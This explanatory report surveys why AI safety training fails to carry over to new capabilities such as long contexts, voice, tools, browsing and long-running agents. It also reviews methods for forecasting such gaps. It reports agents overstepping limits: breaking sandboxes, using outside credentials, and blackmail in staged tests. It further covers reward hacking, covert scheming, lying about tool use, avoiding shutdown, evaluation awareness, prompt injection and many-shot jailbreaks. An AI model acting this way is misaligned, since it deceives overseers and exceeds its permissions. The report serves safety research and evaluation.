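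Other developers have had similar trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of these incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers reflect how much each company had published, so they cannot show whose agents behave worse.

### Sorting the causes

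Experts disagree about what the events have in common. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people built agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive settings. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorized routes, even though their makers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

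Both views fit part of the evidence, and the balance differs from case to case.

| Event | Signs of missing safety training | Signs of other causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Training to remember instructions improved its conduct | A sandbox with weaknesses; greater persistence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | It treated unstated limits as permission | Persistence, sometimes encouraged by standing instructions |
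| Hugging Face attack | Agents trusted messages from unknown agents | Impossible tasks, rewarded cheating and reduced safeguards |
| AISI's tests | Agents overstepped even when the task was solvable | Misconfigured tasks, open internet access and disabled filters |

Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking tests best, because those agents were told to break into things. It fits the long-running model and Sol less well, because their users had asked for ordinary research and coding. Those two cases are stronger evidence of a gap in training, even though they caused far less damage.

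Even when the environment is faulty, the training may be faulty too. Real users will give agents impossible tasks and more access than they need, and a well-trained agent should stop and report the problem. But if developers keep rewarding agents for finishing tasks no matter how they do it, that reward will work against any added safety examples, and covering more situations may not be enough.

The best way to separate these causes would be to give the same agent short and long versions of a task, with and without a legitimate solution, but no developer has published such a comparison. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that agents joined the message exchange more often when they could reason for longer. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to come across the messages, so the finding does not show whether agents become less careful over time or have more opportunities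 to go wrong.

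## What the cases share and why the gap recurs

The table shows who found each gap, how large it was and what reduced it. The sizes come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the cases.

| New capability | In use | Gap documented | Found by | Missing training data | Size of the gap | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs and conversations | 2023–2024 | April 2024; August 2025 for conversations | Anthropic; OpenAI | Inferred | 5 harmful examples had no effect on Claude 2.0; 256 worked consistently | Warnings around the input; training on longer attacks |
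| Images and voice | September 2023 for images; 2024 for voice | 2023–2024; larger losses in 2026 | OpenAI before release; outside researchers later | Inferred | Unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7% in speech; refusals fell from 58% to 26% with pictures in four open models | Safety examples with images; filters |
| Tool calls and computer control | By 2024 | October 2024 | Outside researchers; Anthropic later | Inferred | GPT-4o attempted 12% of harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent | Standing instructions; blocks on forbidden commands |
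| Browsing among strangers' text | By mid-2025 | July and August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Inferred | 23.6% of attacks worked in Anthropic's pilot; no chat comparison | Training on collected attacks; detectors |
| Claude 4 acting alone with email | May 2025 | May 2025 | Anthropic | Admitted in May 2026 | Blackmail in up to 96% of staged runs; no chat comparison | Advice on dilemmas; examples that give reasons |
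| Work lasting hours or days | 2025 | July 2026 | OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute | Partly admitted | Not measured | Training to remember instructions; monitoring of whole sessions |

Only the first three rows compare the new setting with an older one, so it is unclear how much the new setting contributed to the failures in the other three. The images row leaves out Grok's altered photographs because the evidence suggests they resulted from a product decision.

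Developers measured the gap themselves in five of the six cases. They can test for it earlier than anyone else, but they also choose what to publish, so a company that reports little may have gaps that don't appear in any table.

### Who or what sets off the failure

The cases differ in who or what triggers the failure. An attacker carries out many-shot jailbreaking, but a user in distress can weaken a chatbot's safeguards without meaning to. In the tool tests, the user asked for something harmful. A browsing agent can fail because of text a stranger wrote, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved without anyone asking them to.

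Refusal training teaches a model to recognize a harmful request, which is enough only when the harm is in the request. An agent that reads a planted instruction must judge whether it came from someone entitled to give it. When the model comes up with the harmful step itself, it has no harmful request to refuse and must judge its own plan. As models moved from chat to independent work, more of their possible failures were of kinds that refusal training can't address, however many formats and languages the examples included.

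Testing also has to differ with the source of the failure. Attackers change their methods once a defence works, so a fixed test goes out of date. Ordinary users mostly don't adapt in this way, so a sample of real conversations stays informative for longer. Agents that fail without anyone prompting the failure need tests as long as their real tasks.

### The case for missing data

If the gaps come from missing examples, adding those examples should close them. Doing so helped with GPT-4V's refusals of requests containing pictures, Llama 3.1's resistance to many-shot attacks and the long-running model's memory for instructions.

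The right examples are harder to identify. Anthropic got the same improvement from a dataset of chat advice about other people's dilemmas as from one 28 times the size that resembled the test. If the training had lacked only the new format, the data resembling the test should have worked best.

More safety data can even do harm. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, adding refusals to the training data raised the success rate of jailbreaks in a multilingual test by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the refusals of borderline requests reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The missing-data explanation therefore works better if it covers missing lessons as well as missing formats.

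### Why safe behaviour might be harder to generalize

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) offers a less hopeful explanation, arguing that the safe method for a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the most direct method does. An agent could then learn safe behaviour perfectly on its training tasks and still do worse on new ones than an agent that ignores safety.

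Suppose a drone has to fly to a point behind a wall. If the target moves slightly, the direct route, which ignores the wall, also moves slightly, but the safe route may switch from the left side of the wall to the right. A learner that has seen only a few targets can guess the direct route to a new one by interpolating between the direct routes it knows, but interpolating between safe routes may send the drone into the wall.

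The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a function can change:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(a) − f(b)| ÷ |a − b|, over all pairs of different inputs a and b

For example, f(x) = 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, because its output changes three times as much as its input. In the study, the input is a description of the task and the output is the best rule for choosing actions. A higher constant generally makes a function harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

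The proof concerns a simple control problem. A system has a state x, such as a machine's distance from its resting position, which changes at each step:

next x = A·x + B·u + D·w

Here u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The matrices A, B and D determine how strongly the old state, the action and the disturbance affect the new state. The agent receives a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step. Q defines the task by setting how much each deviation matters. R sets the penalty for acting and stays fixed.

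The best action is a matrix K(Q) multiplied by the current state. The unsafe version of K minimizes the expected cost when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The safe version minimizes the cost under the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size. The main theorem compares how sharply the two versions change with the task:

Lip(K safe) ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K unsafe)

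‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a state. The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how closely the extreme values of A, B and R line up. The theorem also requires technical conditions, including a limit on ‖A‖ and matrices that can be applied in any order with the same result.

In the simplest case, with a one-dimensional state and B, R and α all equal to 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). If ‖A‖ is 0.01, the safe rule must be able to change at least about 17 times as sharply as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ is 0.2, the multiplier is about 0.83, and the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe constant was still consistently higher, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

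The guarantee is strongest when ‖A‖ is tiny, meaning the system returns to rest almost by itself. The paper's upper bound on the unsafe constant shrinks in proportion to ‖A‖, so the ratio is large partly because the unsafe controller needs to do very little. The proof shows that safety can be much harder to generalize, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

### From a control problem to a language model

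Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. They measured the imitation error, the distance between the agent's action and the teacher's in the same situation. Each setting has its own scale, so the errors are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, unlimited data | Safe | 0 by definition | 1,266 |
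| | Unsafe | 0 by definition | 14 |
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids banned regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network learned to fly to different target positions. In one version the safe teacher avoided certain regions, and in the other it allowed for the worst force that might push the aircraft off course.

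The customer-records experiment is closest to the six cases. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the student was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 working in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher had rules such as notifying a user before saving personal information and warning about an invalid email address. On new kinds of task, the student's error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one.

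The safe teacher's disadvantage on new tasks is about 90-fold in the linear system with unlimited data, 6- to 8-fold for the quadcopter and 1.5-fold for the language model. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but the language-model result gives no reason to expect a disadvantage close to 90-fold. Imitation error also doesn't measure how often harm occurs, since a student can depart from its teacher without breaking a rule.

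The student was also at a disadvantage because the teacher had the safety rules in its input and the student did not. The student received only the task, the web pages and its own earlier commands, so it had to work out the rules from the teacher's actions. Leading developers train much larger models, often state the rules directly, and use reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation and that their theory covers only linear control. For language models, the study supports testing safety separately on unfamiliar tasks more strongly than it supports the claim that more training must fail.

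### Teaching rules as well as examples

In December 2024, OpenAI blamed some safety failures on making models infer rules from large sets of labelled examples. Its deliberative alignment method is meant to avoid this by training models on the rules themselves. Developers show the rules to a reasoning model while it writes its answers, then remove them before training, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. OpenAI claimed that the method generalizes well to unfamiliar situations, but gave no figures for this in its announcement.

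This approach might ease the problem that Slutzky and colleagues describe, because a model that knows a general rule doesn't have to learn the safe action for every task separately. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a successor method, developed with Apollo Research, to reduce hidden misbehaviour such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. The models also became more aware that they were in a test, which can suppress bad behaviour without changing its cause.

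OpenAI's 2026 work on beneficial traits is more direct evidence of transfer. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with health conversations that rewarded good behaviour. The model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks. In a version that covered many subjects, deceptive tool use also fell, although the added training had not targeted tool use. Of the 53 tests in that version, 30 showed a statistically significant improvement and three a significant decline.

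However, learning to reason about safety does not make a model reliable. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), reasoning models wrote safety examples for student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, which were internally closer to the original model than the safe answers were. Sampling eight answers to each request and keeping the one least like the original model reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics.

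In a significant share of the failures, the same student gave a safe answer more than half the time when asked repeatedly. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports a similar pattern in models trained to refuse, and concludes that they have enough safety knowledge but don't use it consistently in unfamiliar cases. In such cases, training included some relevant data and the model can learn the safe answer, but training has not made it use what it knows reliably.

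### Safety training that survived later training

A gap could also open if training in a new ability erased earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with four open models and 144 simulated tool tasks. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't say how much. One model guessed a dose and entered it before the new safety training, but asked for the amount afterwards.

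All 19 open models in the wider study scored poorly, usually because they acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. Plaut had expected the models to start out safe because their developers had already given them safety training. The result is further evidence that ordinary safety training may not prepare a model to use tools.

Plaut then trained the four models for safety and afterwards for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

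persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

If a model scored 1.50 with helpfulness training only, 2.50 with safety training only and 2.34 with both, persistence would be 84%. These scores are invented, but 84% was also the actual average, with individual models ranging from 64% to about 100%. Plaut tested the models on tasks left out of their training, so the safety gains also carried over to new tasks of the same general kind.

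Later training may do much more damage when it rewards unsafe choices than when its rewards are unrelated to safety. This could explain why Plaut's result seems to conflict with the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which changing 2% of the later examples undid most of what a model had learned. Those examples rewarded breaking the charter, while Plaut's helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety.

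The helpfulness training may also have been weak. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness. Plaut doubts that weak training explains the result but has not ruled it out. The study used one training method, one benchmark and models far from the state of the art.

In these experiments, the safer a training method made the models, the less helpful they became, even when Plaut trained for both at once. GPT-5 scored well on both in the same test, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

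### Transfer across tasks, wordings and permissions

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested whether safety learned with one tool extends to others. It set up several defences using 55 tasks with computer files, then tried them on eight other kinds of software, including a database and a shopping site. Attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time against undefended agents and 16% to 34% of the time against agents with one of the defences. The paper's own method did better in nearly every comparison.

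*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested transfer in more detail with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In a typical task, the model had to complete jobs using its own computation and a limited number of outside requests. It could finish the required work within the limit, but the software let it earn a higher reward by exceeding it. The instructions stated the rules throughout.

Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another that lost one point if it broke any rule. The table shows how often each version finished the work without breaking a rule. The first row covers new tasks of the kind seen in training, and the other rows cover kinds left out of training.

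| Test | Before this training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited allowance | 73% | 25% | 92% |
| Rules about evidence change during the work | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same rules, described as warehouse work | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| The same rules, described as public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Permissions and evidence rules both change | 42% | 45% | 56% |

The penalty's effect carried over well to new wordings of the allowance and to new limits. In 288 attempts, the model trained with the penalty broke a rule for extra reward once, compared with 135 times for the version trained on the task reward alone. The penalized model also adapted when each account had its own allowance, a restriction it had not seen in training, and it used extra resources when it had permission.

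Transfer was much weaker elsewhere. The public-services version used the same rules as the warehouse version, with different descriptions and tool names, yet the model broke a rule or failed to finish in more than half of the attempts. In another experiment, Shen trained the model on software repair and tested it on allocating resources. It broke rules in 39 of 62 attempts, exactly as often as before training, although fewer of those violations earned extra reward.

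Training can make a model unsafe by rewarding rule-breaking, as well as by leaving out safety data. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, continued training on the task reward alone led the model to break a rule for profit in 98% of attempts on the allowance task. The model had been given the rules, but the reward taught it to ignore them. The training behind the Hugging Face attack had a similar fault.

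When permissions and evidence rules both changed, every version completed all of the work, but even the version trained with the penalty broke a rule in 44% of attempts. Slutzky and colleagues would predict this gap between competence and safety, because when an owner withdraws a permission, the job stays the same but the acceptable way of doing it changes abruptly. The gap could also exist because the training data never combined the two kinds of change.

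For language models, there is currently stronger evidence that the gap comes from missing or badly chosen training data, since better data has repaired several of the documented gaps. The evidence that the difficulty is inherent comes mainly from control problems and one very small language model. A developer could test the two explanations by training a model on increasing numbers of rule combinations and measuring how often it completes the task and how often it breaks the rules on new combinations. If violations stayed high after the model had mastered the task, however many combinations it had seen, that would favour the inherent difficulty proposed by Slutzky and colleagues.

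## Whether the gap can be forecast

To forecast a coverage gap, a developer would need to know whether a new capability is coming, whether the model's safe behaviour will carry over to it, and how much new training would make up any shortfall. Researchers have made the most progress on predicting a model's behaviour in settings where they can already test it. They know much less about settings that don't exist yet, or how much training a new setting will require.

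### Planned and unplanned abilities

Developers chose to build longer context windows, voice and browser tools, so nobody had to predict their arrival. The long delay before GPT-4V's release also gave OpenAI time to adapt its safety tests to images.

Other abilities appear during training without developers aiming for them. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 was probably one of these. Researchers disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests.

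Suppose a task has ten steps and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time passes 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 98% it passes 82%. The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who had scored each step separately would have seen the ability developing before the test score rose.

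This argument helps forecasters but doesn't remove the problem. A user needs all ten steps to work, so an ability can still become useful quickly. A developer can track the steps only if it already suspects that the ability is developing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even by smooth measures, until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold.

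A partly developed ability can also hide a gap in safety training. GPT-3.5 seemed safe with encoded requests only because it couldn't read them, and OpenAI's earlier models stayed in their sandbox only because they gave up trying to post the contest result. In both cases, the older model's record would have given false reassurance about its successor.

### Restating known requests

Developers can directly check whether refusals carry over by putting harmful requests that the model already refuses into the new format before release. OpenAI did this with screenshots for GPT-4V and with speech for GPT-4o, and conditioned divergence applies a similar idea to tools. This measures the gap rather than forecasting it, but developers can do it early enough to act on the results.

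The comparison takes many requests to detect a small gap. In the GPT-4o tests, unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in speech. By the standard formula for comparing two separate samples, a developer would need about 2,200 requests in each format for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. Sending the same requests in both formats can reduce the number. The 32 requests in the Base64 study were enough to reveal a large gap but probably too few to detect a small one.

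The method also works only when there is a harmful request to convert. It could not have revealed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, a behavior with no equivalent in text. It also cannot test for planted instructions or for harmful steps that an agent comes up with itself, because in those cases the user's request is harmless in every format.

### What a clean test can rule out

Even a test in the right setting says little about rare failures. If each use of a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is:

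(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 tests about once in twenty tries. A clean result therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but it is compatible with any lower rate. At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out more than one failure per million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent, and a developer learns much less from 1,000 rewordings of one scenario than from 1,000 different scenarios. Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like those tested, so a million chat tests without a failure put no limit on how often the same model will misuse a browser.

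### Extrapolating rare failures

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that sending it produces a harmful answer. A request that the model refused once may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

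Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse requests than any in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, describes how such maximums grow. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

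ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. For the highest-scoring requests, the theory predicts an approximately straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. If Q(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds, then:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, and then extend the line to larger values of n. Converting the score back into a probability P(n) gives a power law, like the one for many-shot jailbreaking:

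−log P(n) = c·n^(−k)

Here k is −1/a and c is e raised to the power b/a. Because a is negative, k is positive, and P(n) rises as the number of requests grows.

This example uses invented numbers, and two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple. In a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. When n increases tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, −log P falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast assumes that −log P will keep falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n.

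| Number of requests | −log P | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

If the developer had decided that no request should succeed more than 1% of the time, the forecast limit would be about 26,000 requests. The original test might well have produced no harmful answers.

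### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 requests on each topic. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many complete answers.

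The extreme-value method's forecasts of the worst request's probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. Some very large misses raised that average, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points because the probabilities were often tiny. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was wrong by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

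The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller but more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each request and searched them for useful harmful information. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

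The researchers also forecast whether any of 100,000 standing instructions for different jobs and personalities would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. The average error was five percentage points, but it rose to 14 when the test had produced no probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently as an agent.

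A deployment can be risky even if each request is very unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk, based on 1,000 test requests, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings. If a developer has a realistic set of browser tasks, the method can therefore estimate how often browser failures will occur, but it can't predict them from chat requests. Testing long-running agents this way would also be slow, because each sample could take hours.

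### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also build tests from what people have already asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders measure how often the replies show unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI uses that rate to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

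The study covers 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
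| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The method predicted a fall from the GPT-5.2 rate, but the rate rose, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. However, the method did predict that lying about tools would roughly triple, an increase that assuming no change would have missed.

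Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replayed conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in seven. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. Many of the rates had barely moved, so that assumption was hard to improve on.

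OpenAI registered its first predictions before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, it improved its method and replaced those predictions. The team later corrected errors in the comparison.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the replay and the product generated answers.

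### Replaying work with tools

Tools' responses are harder to reproduce because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

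A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. Realistic tests of agents are therefore possible, at least for a developer with such detailed records. But a realistic test can still give an inaccurate forecast, and the original session is less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one.

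### Limits of past usage

Past usage can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI discovered calculator hacking only after releasing GPT-5.1. When the researchers later applied the method to that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

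In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI sampled about 700,000 real conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that they could expect to notice any kind that appeared in at least 29 or so conversations per million. The simple limit for 700,000 tests is about four per million. Theirs is higher mainly because they assumed the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. Both the replay and the audit would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

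A product's past conversations contain no uses of an ability it did not have, which is the most serious limitation for forecasting a coverage gap. Conversations from before voice mode contain no interruptions or background noise, and a chatbot's records contain no web pages with planted instructions. The ChatGPT part of the study also left out conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. A developer would first need a limited release to collect realistic examples of a new capability in use. A month after presenting this work, OpenAI described failures by its long-running model that its pre-release tests had missed.

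Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without access to private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll explain that public conversations can be less narrow than hand-written tests. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these older conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers have not checked whether public data works as well for agents.

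### When a model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues measured the problem with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being tested, or that it was thinking about how someone would oversee or grade it.

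| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column shows that the tests were easy to recognize, often from cues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two columns come closer to showing that, but they miss any suspicion the model did not write down. Replayed conversations did well on all three measures, which is a strong reason to use them even though their forecasts are imperfect.

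Models' suspicion that they are being tested had become a bigger problem by late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, despite this apparently large improvement.

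Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the measured rate will be 0.4%, and the developer will underestimate the real rate 25-fold. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. This is an extreme case, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

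Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently after release. It argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings, partly to detect unwritten suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But suppressing these signals may alter other parts of the model's thinking, so the result does not reliably show how it would behave in real use.

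### Predicting what training will spread

The methods described so far require a finished or nearly finished model. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research says it now gives tests second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It has turned to studying how training shapes behaviour, to try to predict which traits will spread.

Apollo Research published a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition on 3 December 2026 with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

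This could complicate the advice to make training more diverse. A model trained on one kind of task can do well with habits specific to that task, but a model trained on hundreds of kinds may do better by working out what the grader rewards each time. Varied training could also spread good behaviour if every environment rewards it, which would fit OpenAI's results with beneficial traits. The danger is greatest when developers add many new tasks to build capabilities and reward only the outcome.

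*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The variety needed, plotted against the starting rate on logarithmic scales, forms a nearly straight line. Real training may not follow such a simple rule.

The evidence from actual models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the second result does not refute the first, but it is a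 reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

### An equation for how fast behaviour changes

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simpler equation for predicting how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning. In the method it uses, the model writes several answers to the same task, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The speed of the change depends on how common the behaviour already is and how much the reward favours it:

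dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, log(π ÷ (1 − π)). The left side of the equation is the rate at which L changes during training. The variable g is the reward for answers with the behaviour minus the reward for answers without it, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores, so it is negative if the reward penalizes the behaviour. The constant κη reflects how fast the model learns. The researchers estimated it from one training run and reused it for others.

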